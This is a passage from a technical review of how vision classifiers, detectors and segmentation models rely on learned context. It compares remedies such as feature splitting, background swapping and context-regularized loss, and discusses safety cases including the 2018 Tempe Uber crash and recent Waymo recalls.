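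The car in the flooded street can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the object part gives car 3 more points than boat and the water gives boat 2 more points than car, the label is car by a margin of 1. If a stronger association raises the water's 2 points to 4, the label becomes boat. The combination term usually helps in familiar scenes but is weak for pairs that were rare in training, so an unfamiliar scene both removes support for the right class and adds support for the wrong one.

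Models that answer questions about images have a similar weakness. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) began with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, then changed the objects asked about while keeping the photographs and the correct answers. For a photograph of a baseball field, a question about a baseball bat became one about a vehicle, which was also there. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones, where random guessing would give about 50. Image quality can't explain the drop, because the photographs were the same, but the vehicle may have been harder to see than the bat.

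The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about COCO photographs. Half are about objects that are present but that GPT-5 considered unlikely, given a list of the larger things in the scene. The other half are about absent objects that CLIP rated as a good match for a similar image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. GPT-5 missed 29 percent of the present objects and wrongly reported 11 percent of the absent ones. It missed large objects as well as small ones, finding 84 percent of the large ones, compared with 94 percent on an older set of questions whose objects suited their scenes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

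Training Qwen3-VL on 600 questions of this kind raised its score to 82.8. Most of the gain came from fewer false reports, and the share of present objects it found rose only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent.

### Pasting unusual company into the training images

Gairola and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by changing the training images. Developers already paste cut-out objects into photographs to add variety, usually without regard to what the photograph shows. *Anchor-atypicality sampling* makes unusual company more likely. It takes the class *a* of the largest object in the photograph and chooses the class *j* of each pasted object with a probability proportional to

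exp(β · (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

where β is 3.5 and pairs that never occur together count as having an NPMI of −1. A class with an NPMI of −0.4 is then about 4 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.4, and a class that never occurs with *a* is about 12 times as likely. The method applies this sampling only late in training, along with 7,805 extra scenes of unusual pairs. It then averages the resulting weights with those of the model trained by ordinary pasting.

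The table gives the gap for the DINOv3 classifier. The Objects365 column uses that collection's own counts.

| Training | Rendered scenes | COCO photographs | Objects365 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| With objects pasted from other photographs | 4.3 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| With real and generated objects pasted | −0.7 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| The same, with the new sampling | −0.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

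Ordinary pasting and the new sampling both eliminated the gap on rendered scenes. On COCO photographs, the gap was 1.6 points smaller than with standard training, but the sampling itself contributed only 0.2 points of that. Averaged over four training runs each, the last two rows differ by only 0.1 points. On Objects365, no version of pasting made much difference. The sampling helped the Co-DINO detector more, raising average precision on unusual COCO photographs by 1.3 points over ordinary pasting, but a gap of 8.5 points remained.

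The extra training scenes come from the same generator as the benchmark, so the models may have improved simply by learning what its pictures look like. Gairola and colleagues found that the improvement held for classes that never appeared in the extra scenes, and also when a smaller version of Stable Diffusion rendered the test images. These checks rule out the simplest kind of overfitting, but both generators belong to the same family.

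Photographs with pasted objects also resemble rendered scenes of unusual combinations in a more basic way that may matter as much. Both contain several separate, unrelated objects, so training on the first prepares a model well for the second. Real photographs of unusual combinations also have clutter, overlap and poor light, and a method that only varies which objects appear together can't remove the errors these cause. The small improvement on real photographs is the better estimate of the method's practical benefit.

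The researchers also tried the opposite approach, using inpainting to erase the companion from training photographs that contained exactly two classes. The gap narrowed only slightly on rendered scenes, from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and widened on COCO photographs, from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that training a model on many images of an object alone doesn't teach it to recognise that object beside others it rarely appears with. Shetty and colleagues had more success with erasing objects, but on a different measure, the stability of labels after an object is removed.

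### From recognising objects to labelling pixels

None of the models in these tests assigns a class to every pixel, so applying the results to semantic segmentation is an inference. The main reason for it is that many segmentation systems are built on the same pretrained networks. If DINOv3's features already mix an object with its usual surroundings, a segmentation model that uses those features starts with the same problem.

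There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. On the rendered scenes, the two detectors, trained on labels that show where each object is, lost far less than the classifier, though detectors and classifiers are scored on different measures. Segmentation models are trained on even more detailed labels. In the CAFE test, which examined segmentation directly, new surroundings seldom led SAM 3 to accept a wrong name. STRANGE-Bench isn't a fair test of SAM 3, because every scene in which SAM 3 failed to find an object was discarded. The benchmark also doesn't include surfaces such as road or sidewalk, whose labels changed in about a fifth of images when Shetty and colleagues erased cars.

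### Segmenting a shuffled scene

Other studies measure how well segmentation models work when the scene no longer makes sense. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation*, tested 23 segmentation networks trained on ordinary images. They divided each test image into 32 irregular cells by choosing 32 random points and assigning every pixel to the nearest one. They then filled each cell with a piece from a random position in the same image, so a piece of road might end up above a piece of sky, and rearranged the correct labels in the same way.

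A second version of each image has the same layout but no texture. A smoothing process spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, so a brick wall becomes a plain red area with its outline intact. The table gives mIoU in percent for six of the networks. The first three are convolutional and the last three are transformers.

| Network | Cityscapes, original | Shuffled | Smoothed | ADE20K, original | Shuffled | Smoothed |
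|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 77.9 | 36.6 | 15.4 | 41.0 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 80.2 | 34.6 | 17.9 | 44.6 | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 80.8 | 32.1 | 21.1 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 83.5 | 41.9 | 39.7 | 53.0 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| SegFormer | 81.9 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 11.7 | 24.9 |
| SETR | 76.2 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 46.3 | 12.7 | 29.5 |

On shuffled images, these networks kept about 40 to 50 percent of their original score on Cityscapes and about 20 to 30 percent on ADE20K. A network that gave every pixel the same label could score at most 5 percent on Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and less than 1 percent on ADE20K. The networks can therefore label many pieces of a scene without the usual arrangement around them, so they do not depend entirely on layout. On Cityscapes, removing texture hurt the convolutional networks more than shuffling did.

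The transformers did much better than the convolutional networks on smoothed images. The closest comparison is between the two Mask2Former models, whose designs differ only in the underlying network. The transformer model scored higher on both altered versions of both datasets, so its ability to draw on the whole image did not make it more fragile when the image was scrambled.

This is only partial evidence against reliance on context, because shuffling leaves much of the context intact. In a full-size Cityscapes photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the average cell has the area of a 256-pixel square, which is large enough to hold a distant car and the road under it. The ADE20K images were 512 pixels on a side, so their cells were about 90 pixels across, which may help explain the lower scores there. More importantly, every piece comes from the same photograph, so the shuffled image usually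 contains most of the same classes. PSPNet's summary of the whole scene would still indicate a street. Shuffling disrupts position and neighbourhood but largely preserves image-level co-occurrence. Filling the cells from other photographs would disrupt co-occurrence too.

The loss of accuracy is equally hard to attribute. Shuffling cuts objects into pieces and creates sharp false edges, so even a network that ignored context would make more mistakes.

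Heinert and colleagues combine the two altered versions into a measure of *shape bias*:

shape bias = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

Q_S is a network's score on smoothed images, Q_T is its score on shuffled ones, and s and t are the averages of these scores over all the networks tested. On Cityscapes, the measure ranges from 0.37 for PSPNet to 0.65 for SETR among the networks in the table. A value of 0.5 means only that a network is typical of those tested. The measure's name can also mislead, because a smoothed image preserves the layout of the scene as well as the outlines of objects. A high value may reflect good use of an object's shape, its surroundings or both.

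### Learning from texture without a scene

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, removed context from the training images instead. They cut out patches of each class, stitched them into one large mosaic per class, and divided each new image into irregular cells filled with pieces of randomly chosen mosaics. In these images, a cell of road is as likely to border sky as sidewalk. A network trained on them can learn what road looks like, but not where in a scene it usually appears or what usually appears with it.

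The researchers trained other networks on ordinary images, smoothed images, or the colours of single pixels, and tested them all on ordinary images. The table gives mIoU in percent on a 33-class version of PASCAL-Context.

| Training images | Cityscapes, convolutional | Cityscapes, transformer | PASCAL-Context, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.2 | 66.4 | 45.5 |
| Smoothed | 42.2 | 50.5 | 31.3 |
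| Random cells of texture | 20.1 | 31.9 | 17.8 |
| Single pixels | 11.3 | not tested | 4.9 |

The convolutional network trained on random cells labelled 72 percent of Cityscapes pixels correctly, although its mIoU was only 20.1 percent. It did well on road, vegetation and buildings, which cover most of the image, and badly on small objects and along edges. Local appearance is probably more informative than these scores suggest, because the network had not been trained on any real scenes. The transformer scored higher, which suggests that a better network can extract more information from the same patches.

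The results for road qualify the idea that models need context most when they label surfaces. Models can evidently recognise much of the road in Cityscapes from its colour and texture, and use context for the harder patches. How well texture works without context depends on the dataset. In images from the driving simulator CARLA, which reuses a limited number of textures, the network trained on random cells correctly labelled 90 percent of pixels away from the edges, compared with 75 percent in Cityscapes and 40 percent in PASCAL-Context.

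## Trials of training methods meant to reduce reliance on context

Networks can learn much about a class from its texture, but ordinary training does little to make them use texture when the surroundings predict the label just as well. Researchers have tried to change this by altering a network's features, its training images, its loss function, or the way it combines evidence after training. Most of these trials used classifiers, so applying their results to segmentation is again an inference.

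### Reserving features for objects on their own

COCO's training photographs include 2,180 with skis and a person but only 29 with skis and no person. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, reserved half of a classifier's features for learning from photographs like those 29. The classifier's last layer multiplies its features x by learned weights W, so its score for a class can be split into two parts:

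score = W_oᵀx_o + W_sᵀx_s

The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, and find the 20 classes whose predicted probability falls most when a frequent companion is absent.
2. Continue training. When a photograph shows skis with a person, use and adjust both halves as usual.
3. When it shows skis without a person, replace x_s with its recent average and adjust only W_o. This half then has to recognise skis without help from the person.
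4. Give those rare photographs more weight in the loss, equal to the square root of the ratio between the two counts. For skis, this is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

After training, the classifier uses both halves on every photograph, so it can still draw on context.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method from scratch. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, reran it to compare it with their own method. The table gives mean average precision in percent for the 20 classes. This metric measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that don't.

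| Study | Without usual companion, standard | Without, split features | With usual companion, standard | With, split features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 24.5 | 28.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | 23.9 | 28.1 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 24.1 | 26.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

The improvement appears all three times, with a small drawback. A simpler method, multiplying the loss on the rare photographs by ten, raised the first score further, to 30.4, but lowered the score with the usual companion to 60.8.

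The large gap between the standard scores, 24.5 and 66.2, which Singh and colleagues take as clear evidence of contextual bias, overstates the effect of context because average precision also depends on how many images contain the object. The test set has 984 photographs of skis with a person, 9 of skis without one, and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of the skis in both groups and wrongly reports skis in 100 other photographs. Then 787 of its 887 detections (89 percent) are right for skis with a person, but only about 7 of 107 (7 percent) for skis without one. The change within each group is a fairer measure of the remedy, though it is uncertain for skis because only nine photographs show them without a person.

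The method is also sensitive to its settings. Kim and colleagues found that splitting the features alone scored 23.6 and the extra weight alone scored 24.0, so neither part helped without the other. They also tried seven ways of dividing the 2,048 features, and three scored below the standard classifier on objects that appeared without the object they usually occur with. On a dataset of animal attributes, they could not reproduce the original improvement.

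### Blending, swapping and generating training images

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *SegMix*, tested a remedy on segmentation itself. They blended two training photographs into one, giving one more weight. The network had to produce a separate label map for each photograph, which forced it to work out which patterns belonged together. They then trained it further on unblended photographs, penalizing any output in the map previously used for the fainter photograph.

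The method picks a fainter photograph whose classes often appear with those in the main one. For example, it might blend a photograph of a person with one of a motorcycle. This is meant to make the network separate objects that usually appear together. Gairola and colleagues used the opposite sampling, which makes unusual pairs more likely.

On PASCAL VOC, this method raised the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 network from 77.1 to 78.9 percent. Blending each photograph with one from every other class gave 77.9 percent, while an existing method that blends at random lowered the score to 76.2. The first method therefore did not reduce ordinary accuracy, although the extra outputs and the second round of training may account for some of the gain.

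It is less clear whether the network came to rely less on context. Islam and colleagues compared horses, motorbikes, bicycles, bottles and cars in photographs with and without a person. With blending, the average score over the five classes rose from 84.8 to 86.7 without a person and from 85.3 to 86.7 with one. Bottles best support the idea of reduced reliance, because the original network scored 4.3 points lower on them without a person and blending nearly closed that gap. But the original network already scored higher on horses, motorbikes and cars without a person, probably because riders and passers-by hide parts of them. The test has only 20 to 45 photographs per group, and a car without a person is not unusual.

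In another test, the method beat the original network on images whose classes seldom appear together in training, at every level of rarity. Random blending did nearly as well at some levels, so the choice of photographs may matter little for rare combinations.

Background swapping breaks the link between object and setting more directly. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated it for classifiers:

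1. People mark which patches show the object in a few hundred training images (287 for Waterbirds).
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate object from background in all the other images.
3. An inpainting network fills the hole that each object leaves.
4. During training, a program pastes each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, so a land bird appears on water about half the time.

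They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst. When every training bird was in its usual setting, ordinary training reached 33.4 percent and background swapping 92.2 percent. Group reweighting, which Achara and colleagues had tried on segmentation with little success, reached 27.6 percent on the same data, but 82.2 percent when the training set included some birds in unusual settings. Reweighting can only emphasise exceptions already in the data, whereas swapping creates them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches, also for classifiers.

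The Waterbirds result probably overstates the benefit for real photographs, because the test images are composites much like those the method creates. Filling the holes with a flat average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points, which suggests that realism matters little on this test. The method's other tests use computer-generated dogs and vehicles, and on the easiest dog test it did not improve worst-group accuracy.

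Liang and colleagues trained models on generated images and tested them on real COCO photographs. Cutting a person out of a photograph often leaves an implausible scene, such as skis floating in the air. Their method, DecoupleGen, instead adapts an image generator to one training photograph at a time, so that it learns what the background looks like. DecoupleGen then prompts the generator for the same kind of scene with the object but without its usual companion, so the skis can appear somewhere plausible. A segmentation model filters out images in which the companion still appears.

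With 96,000 such images, average precision on the 20 classes rose from 24.1 to 29.5 percent without the usual companion, and from 64.8 to 66.4 percent with it. Both results are better than those for feature splitting, but they may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on context. Liang and colleagues also calculated the ratio between a class's average predicted probability with its companion and without it. This ratio improved for only 3 of 14 pairs, compared with 8 of 14 for feature splitting. They point out that a method can improve the ratio just by getting worse at images that include the companion, so neither the ratio nor average precision is enough alone. The generator also introduced biases of its own, placing wine glasses and apples on dining tables more often than they appeared there in the original photographs.

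### Penalising evidence from the background

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, changed the loss. In many convolutional classifiers, the score for a class is a sum of contributions from each position in the image, as in a class activation map. Let Cₖ be the amount by which a position favours the correct class over class k. The new loss for one image is

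loss = log Σₖ exp( − Σ_object Cₖ + Σ_context |Cₖ| )

The first inner sum covers positions on the object and the second covers all other positions. Ordinary cross-entropy has −Cₖ in both sums, so evidence from the background lowers the loss as much as evidence from the object. With this loss, any contribution from the background raises the loss, whether it favours the right class or the wrong one.

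Suppose an image has two possible classes, and the object adds 2 to the correct class's lead over the other while the background, treated as a single position, adds 3. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007, which leaves little to improve. The new loss is log(1 + e¹), or about 1.31. It would fall to 0.13 if the background contributed nothing, so training pushes the background's contribution towards zero.

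The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. Every training bird was in its usual setting.

| Test images | Ordinary loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual setting | 98.7 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds, unusual setting | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet with replaced backgrounds | 74.8 | 75.8 |

If all errors count equally, the new loss is worth using on Waterbirds once about 12 percent of birds are in unusual settings. On ImageNet, it is worth using only if more than half the images have a replaced background. A version with a finer grid of positions lowers that share to about a third.

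The method needs a mask of the object in each training image, though a rough one from an existing segmentation model is enough. It does not extend naturally to transformers, because self-attention mixes information between positions. Convolutional networks have a milder form of the same problem, because their features on the bird can contain information about the water, and the penalty does not apply to that information. This would matter even more in segmentation, where the score for a pixel on the bird comes from the features at that pixel, so there may be no separate background contribution to penalise.

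### Classifying the object and the whole picture separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, leave context in and decide for each image whether to use it. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and gives each an objectness score w. A classifier then labels each cropped box and the whole picture, each with a confidence p. The method picks the crop with the highest product wp and keeps its label if

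w_crop · p_crop > w_max · p_full

where w_max is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise, it uses the label for the whole picture.

In one example, CLIP labels the crop of a car as a plug with 46 percent confidence and the whole picture as a car with 80 percent confidence. In another, it correctly labels the crop of an apple with 99 percent confidence but labels the whole picture as a tennis ball with 89 percent confidence. If the chosen crop also has the highest objectness score, the two weights cancel. The rule then uses the whole picture for the car and the crop for the apple, and labels both correctly.

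The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ConvNeXt classifier without further training. The last column gives results for an ordinary centre crop, which trims the edges of every picture regardless of where the object is.

| Test images | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Hard ImageNet (backgrounds strongly linked to classes) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
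| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds and viewpoints) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 13.8 |

The combined method kept most of the crop's advantage in unusual settings without losing accuracy in ordinary ones. But the centre crop did nearly as well on animals with rare backgrounds and on ObjectNet, so much of the improvement there may come from showing the object larger. The results on ImageNet-A are better evidence that finding the object matters. Janouskova and colleagues also acknowledge that combining any two predictions tends to help.

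The rule depends on the whole-picture classifier being less confident when context misleads it. On generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and test, a classifier trained on whole pictures scored 37.9 percent and one trained on crops scored 94.3 percent, but the combination scored only 83.0 percent. The whole-picture classifier must have been confident enough in some of its wrong labels to override correct labels from the crop classifier.

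### Whether to remove context or weigh it

Researchers disagree about how much a good model should rely on context. Roder and Schweighofer want a classifier whose output does not depend on the background. Setpal and Liu accept a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images because they consider the correlations behind that accuracy often undesirable. Janouskova and colleagues oppose calling frequent combinations of object and background "spurious" because this ignores how much context contributes to recognition. Singh and colleagues also argue that context is useful and "cannot be simply removed".

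A model that ignores context can lose accuracy on partly hidden objects. Suppose only a wheel is visible behind a fence, and its appearance favours motorcycle over bicycle by 3 to 2. The fence surrounds a bicycle rack, where bicycles outnumber motorcycles by 20 to 1. A model that ignores the rack labels the object a motorcycle. A model that combines the evidence gets odds of about 13 to 1 for bicycle, so it is right in about 93 percent of such cases, compared with about 7 percent for the model that ignores the rack. If the fence were removed and the object was a motorcycle, its full appearance would outweigh the rack and both models would be right.

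Parikh and colleagues found the same loss with real objects in low-resolution photographs. It also occurs with fungi, since many species grow in particular habitats. Cropping pictures to the fungus lowered a classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 45.0 percent, and adding the whole picture back raised it to 48.2 percent.

Training without any normal context can reduce accuracy much more. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes detectors for five classes that were trained only on objects pasted into random scenes. Their average precision on ordinary test photographs was 33.8, compared with 50.7 for detectors trained normally. (These are averages of the paper's five class scores. The paper gives the baseline average as 48.7, which doesn't match those scores.) Enlarging each object slightly and pasting it back in its own place gave 51.6,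 so the pasted edges did not cause the drop. When random pasting only supplemented ordinary images, it made almost no difference in the same study, and Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) found solid gains from it on COCO in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*.

The best argument for ignoring context is that a network may give it too much weight, as in the earlier example of the car in the flooded street. The generated dogs show that a rule based on confidence can't always correct such mistakes. If a model will be used in places where the surroundings are arbitrary or unknown, removing context may be safer.

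For semantic segmentation, though, weighing context seems the better aim, because a patch of paving alone often doesn't show whether it is road or sidewalk. Janouskova and colleagues note that segmentation methods already combine background suppression with context, but they found none that modelled the object separately and then fused the results. Guo and colleagues later built a product of experts for damaged buildings that comes close, since clear evidence from a building can outweigh evidence from its neighbours.

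### Which trials are convincing

A convincing trial needs real images of objects in unusual surroundings, because success on composite images may not carry over to real ones. Accuracy in usual surroundings should not fall, since a model can narrow the gap between usual and unusual surroundings by doing worse in the usual ones. The training and test images should not be made by the same method. The table applies these standards to the main methods above.

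| Method | Real unusual-context images | Accuracy in usual context | Test made independently of the method | Tested on segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Yes, but few for some classes | Down 0.2 to 0.7 points | Yes | No |
| SegMix | A few rare combinations | Up | Yes | Yes |
| Background swapping | No | Not reported separately | Partly, since Waterbirds uses similar composites | No |
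| DecoupleGen | Yes, but few for some classes | Up 1.6 points | Yes | No |
| Context-regularized loss | No, backgrounds replaced | Down 1 to 4 points | Yes | No |
| Object crop with whole picture | Yes | Equal or higher on most sets | Yes | No |

DecoupleGen and the method that combines a crop with the whole picture come closest to meeting all three criteria, but both are classification methods. Gairola and colleagues also tested their sampling of unusual pairs on real photographs, though only for classification and detection. SegMix is a segmentation method and improves ordinary accuracy, but there is little evidence of how well it handles unusual contexts. Islam and colleagues ran it on UnRel and the Out-of-Context collection, but they had no masks to score the results against and could show only example pictures.

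Training on images with objects erased, as Shetty and colleagues did, is still the best-supported method for ordinary scene parsing, because it improved results on real photographs without cars with little performance loss elsewhere. Those results come from one convolutional network, and repeating the experiment on a current transformer would show whether the method still helps.

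## What this means where safety depends on the output

A benchmark score is an average over the mix of usual and unusual cases that the benchmark's makers collected. In use, the mix depends on where the model is deployed, such as a particular city or an area hit by an earthquake. If the model fails much more often on unusual cases, its error rate can rise sharply in a new place where those cases are more common, even though the model has not changed.

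### The same model in a different place

Damage mapping provides the figures for an example. In the xBD disasters other than floods, 10 percent of damaged buildings stood among mostly intact ones. In the town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, Guo and colleagues counted 75 such buildings out of 176, or 43 percent. The models they tested on xBD detected 50 to 68 percent of this isolated damage, so take 60 percent as typical, and assume that a model detects 95 percent of all other damage. If *u* is the isolated share, then

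share of damage missed = u × 0.40 + (1 − u) × 0.05

| Per 100 damaged buildings | xBD without floods | İslahiye |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated buildings | 10 | 43 |
| Isolated buildings missed | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| Other buildings missed | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| All missed | 8.5 | 20 |

The model misses more than twice as many damaged buildings. This result doesn't depend much on the choice of 60 percent as the detection rate for isolated damage. At 50 percent, misses rise from 9.5 to 24 percent, and at 68 percent, they rise from 7.7 to 17 percent.

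Overall accuracy would hardly change if a model missed 20 percent of the damaged buildings in İslahiye instead of 8.5 percent. Of the 2,496 labelled buildings there, 2,320 are intact, so the higher miss rate would add only about 20 errors and lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

The calculation isolates one effect and doesn't predict what happened in the town. The models that Guo and colleagues ran there mislabelled most of the destroyed buildings, probably in part because the buildings and images were unlike those in their training data.

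### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software depended on where people usually cross.

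The car had a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to detect objects and classify each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane could have the goal of travelling along that lane.
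- An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

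| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
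| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software's wrong path predictions used up the time available for braking. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

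The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had reason to expect people to cross there, because its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

It is less clear how much the missing crosswalk affected the classification. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gave this as a reason for both the wrong class and the wrong path. The rules above explain the wrong path, but the NTSB did not explain how the lack of a crosswalk would have changed the class. It also stated that the system could identify pedestrians, and it attributed the wrong class partly to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

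The missing goal was therefore an assumption that engineers had designed into a system with several kinds of sensor. No segmentation model had learned it from photographs, so the crash is not evidence that such models learn shortcuts like it. As an analogy, the crash supports only the point that an assumption about where people belong can hold on most days and still lead a system to detect someone without treating them as a hazard.

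The two kinds of assumption also differ in how easily developers can correct them. After the crash, Uber's engineers could find the rule and change it. They added crossing away from a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. A segmentation network has no such rule to edit, so developers have to infer its assumptions from tests.

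### Official reports since 2025

No official incident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a failure to a model's reliance on learned context. Several do describe failures in unusual surroundings, where one would expect that cause.

In June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times since early April, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, two possible reasons: the car wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The second could involve context, since a closed freeway looks much like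 an open one apart from its signs and cones. But a missed sign or a lack of training examples could also explain it.

Two other defect descriptions suggest that the car had recognised the scene and then behaved wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped for school buses but set off again too early. In November 2026, NHTSA was examining whether the software fix for the school-bus problem had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On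 The Same Day*).

A better-documented crash shows why investigators might not detect a model's reliance on learned context even if it contributed to a crash. In March 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 72 mph on a Philadelphia freeway at night, and two people died. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, speeding and disengagement, probably while using a phone.

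The Ford's forward camera had not detected a threat. Its combined radar and camera data registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, and automatic braking required a confidence of 5. A car standing in a freeway lane is an unusual combination, and the NTSB noted that human drivers would not have expected one there at 3 a.m. But it was also dark, and another car, which swerved out of the way shortly before the crash, may have hidden the stationary one until late. The system recorded only the last 2 seconds before the crash, so the NTSB couldn't determine when that car had changed lanes.

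The recorded pictures are of little help because the system saved only one per second, at 120 by 160 pixels. If the longer side covers 50 degrees, a car 30 metres away is about 10 pixels wide. To test for learned context, investigators would need the original images and the exact version of the network, so that they could change the surroundings and run it again. If the label changed, that would show that the surroundings mattered in those images, but not that co-occurrence in the training data was the reason. Recall filings describe what a vehicle did, which doesn't require this analysis. The lack of official cases is therefore weak evidence that learned context has caused no accidents.

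### From a wrong pixel to a collision

A wrong label in a driving system causes harm only if several other parts of the system fail to catch it. The system may combine camera images with radar and lidar, track objects over time, and check whether the space ahead is empty.

Tracking over time removes brief errors, but it helps much less when an object's surroundings cause the error, because they hardly change between pictures. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures per second and the network misses an object in one picture out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if unusual surroundings make the network miss the object in one scene out of ten, and the error lasts for that half second, the chance of five misses in a row is still about 1 in 10.

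A free-space check uses distance measurements to find anything that stands above the road surface. It doesn't need to identify the object, so it can find a cow or a fallen tree that the network has labelled as road. Road and sidewalk labels often changed when Shetty and colleagues erased cars from images, but the check is less useful for telling these two apart because they may differ only by a low kerb. Standing water is also difficult to detect this way because it is nearly level with the road.

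A second sensor helps only if the system acts on what that sensor detects. The NTSB considered the radar alone the most likely source of the late detection in the Philadelphia crash. Overpasses and other fixed structures can cause false radar detections, so manufacturers may design the system to delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has detected. Because most such detections are harmless, this rule works like a contextual prior built in by engineers, and it can fail when the object is a stopped car.

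An independent system might have helped in Tempe. The test car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

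Damage maps can have fewer safeguards. If a relief team uses a map to decide which streets to visit, nobody may check a collapsed house that the model has labelled intact. Sending the least certain labels to a human reviewer would help, but a score based on uncertainty, such as the flip-risk score, misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

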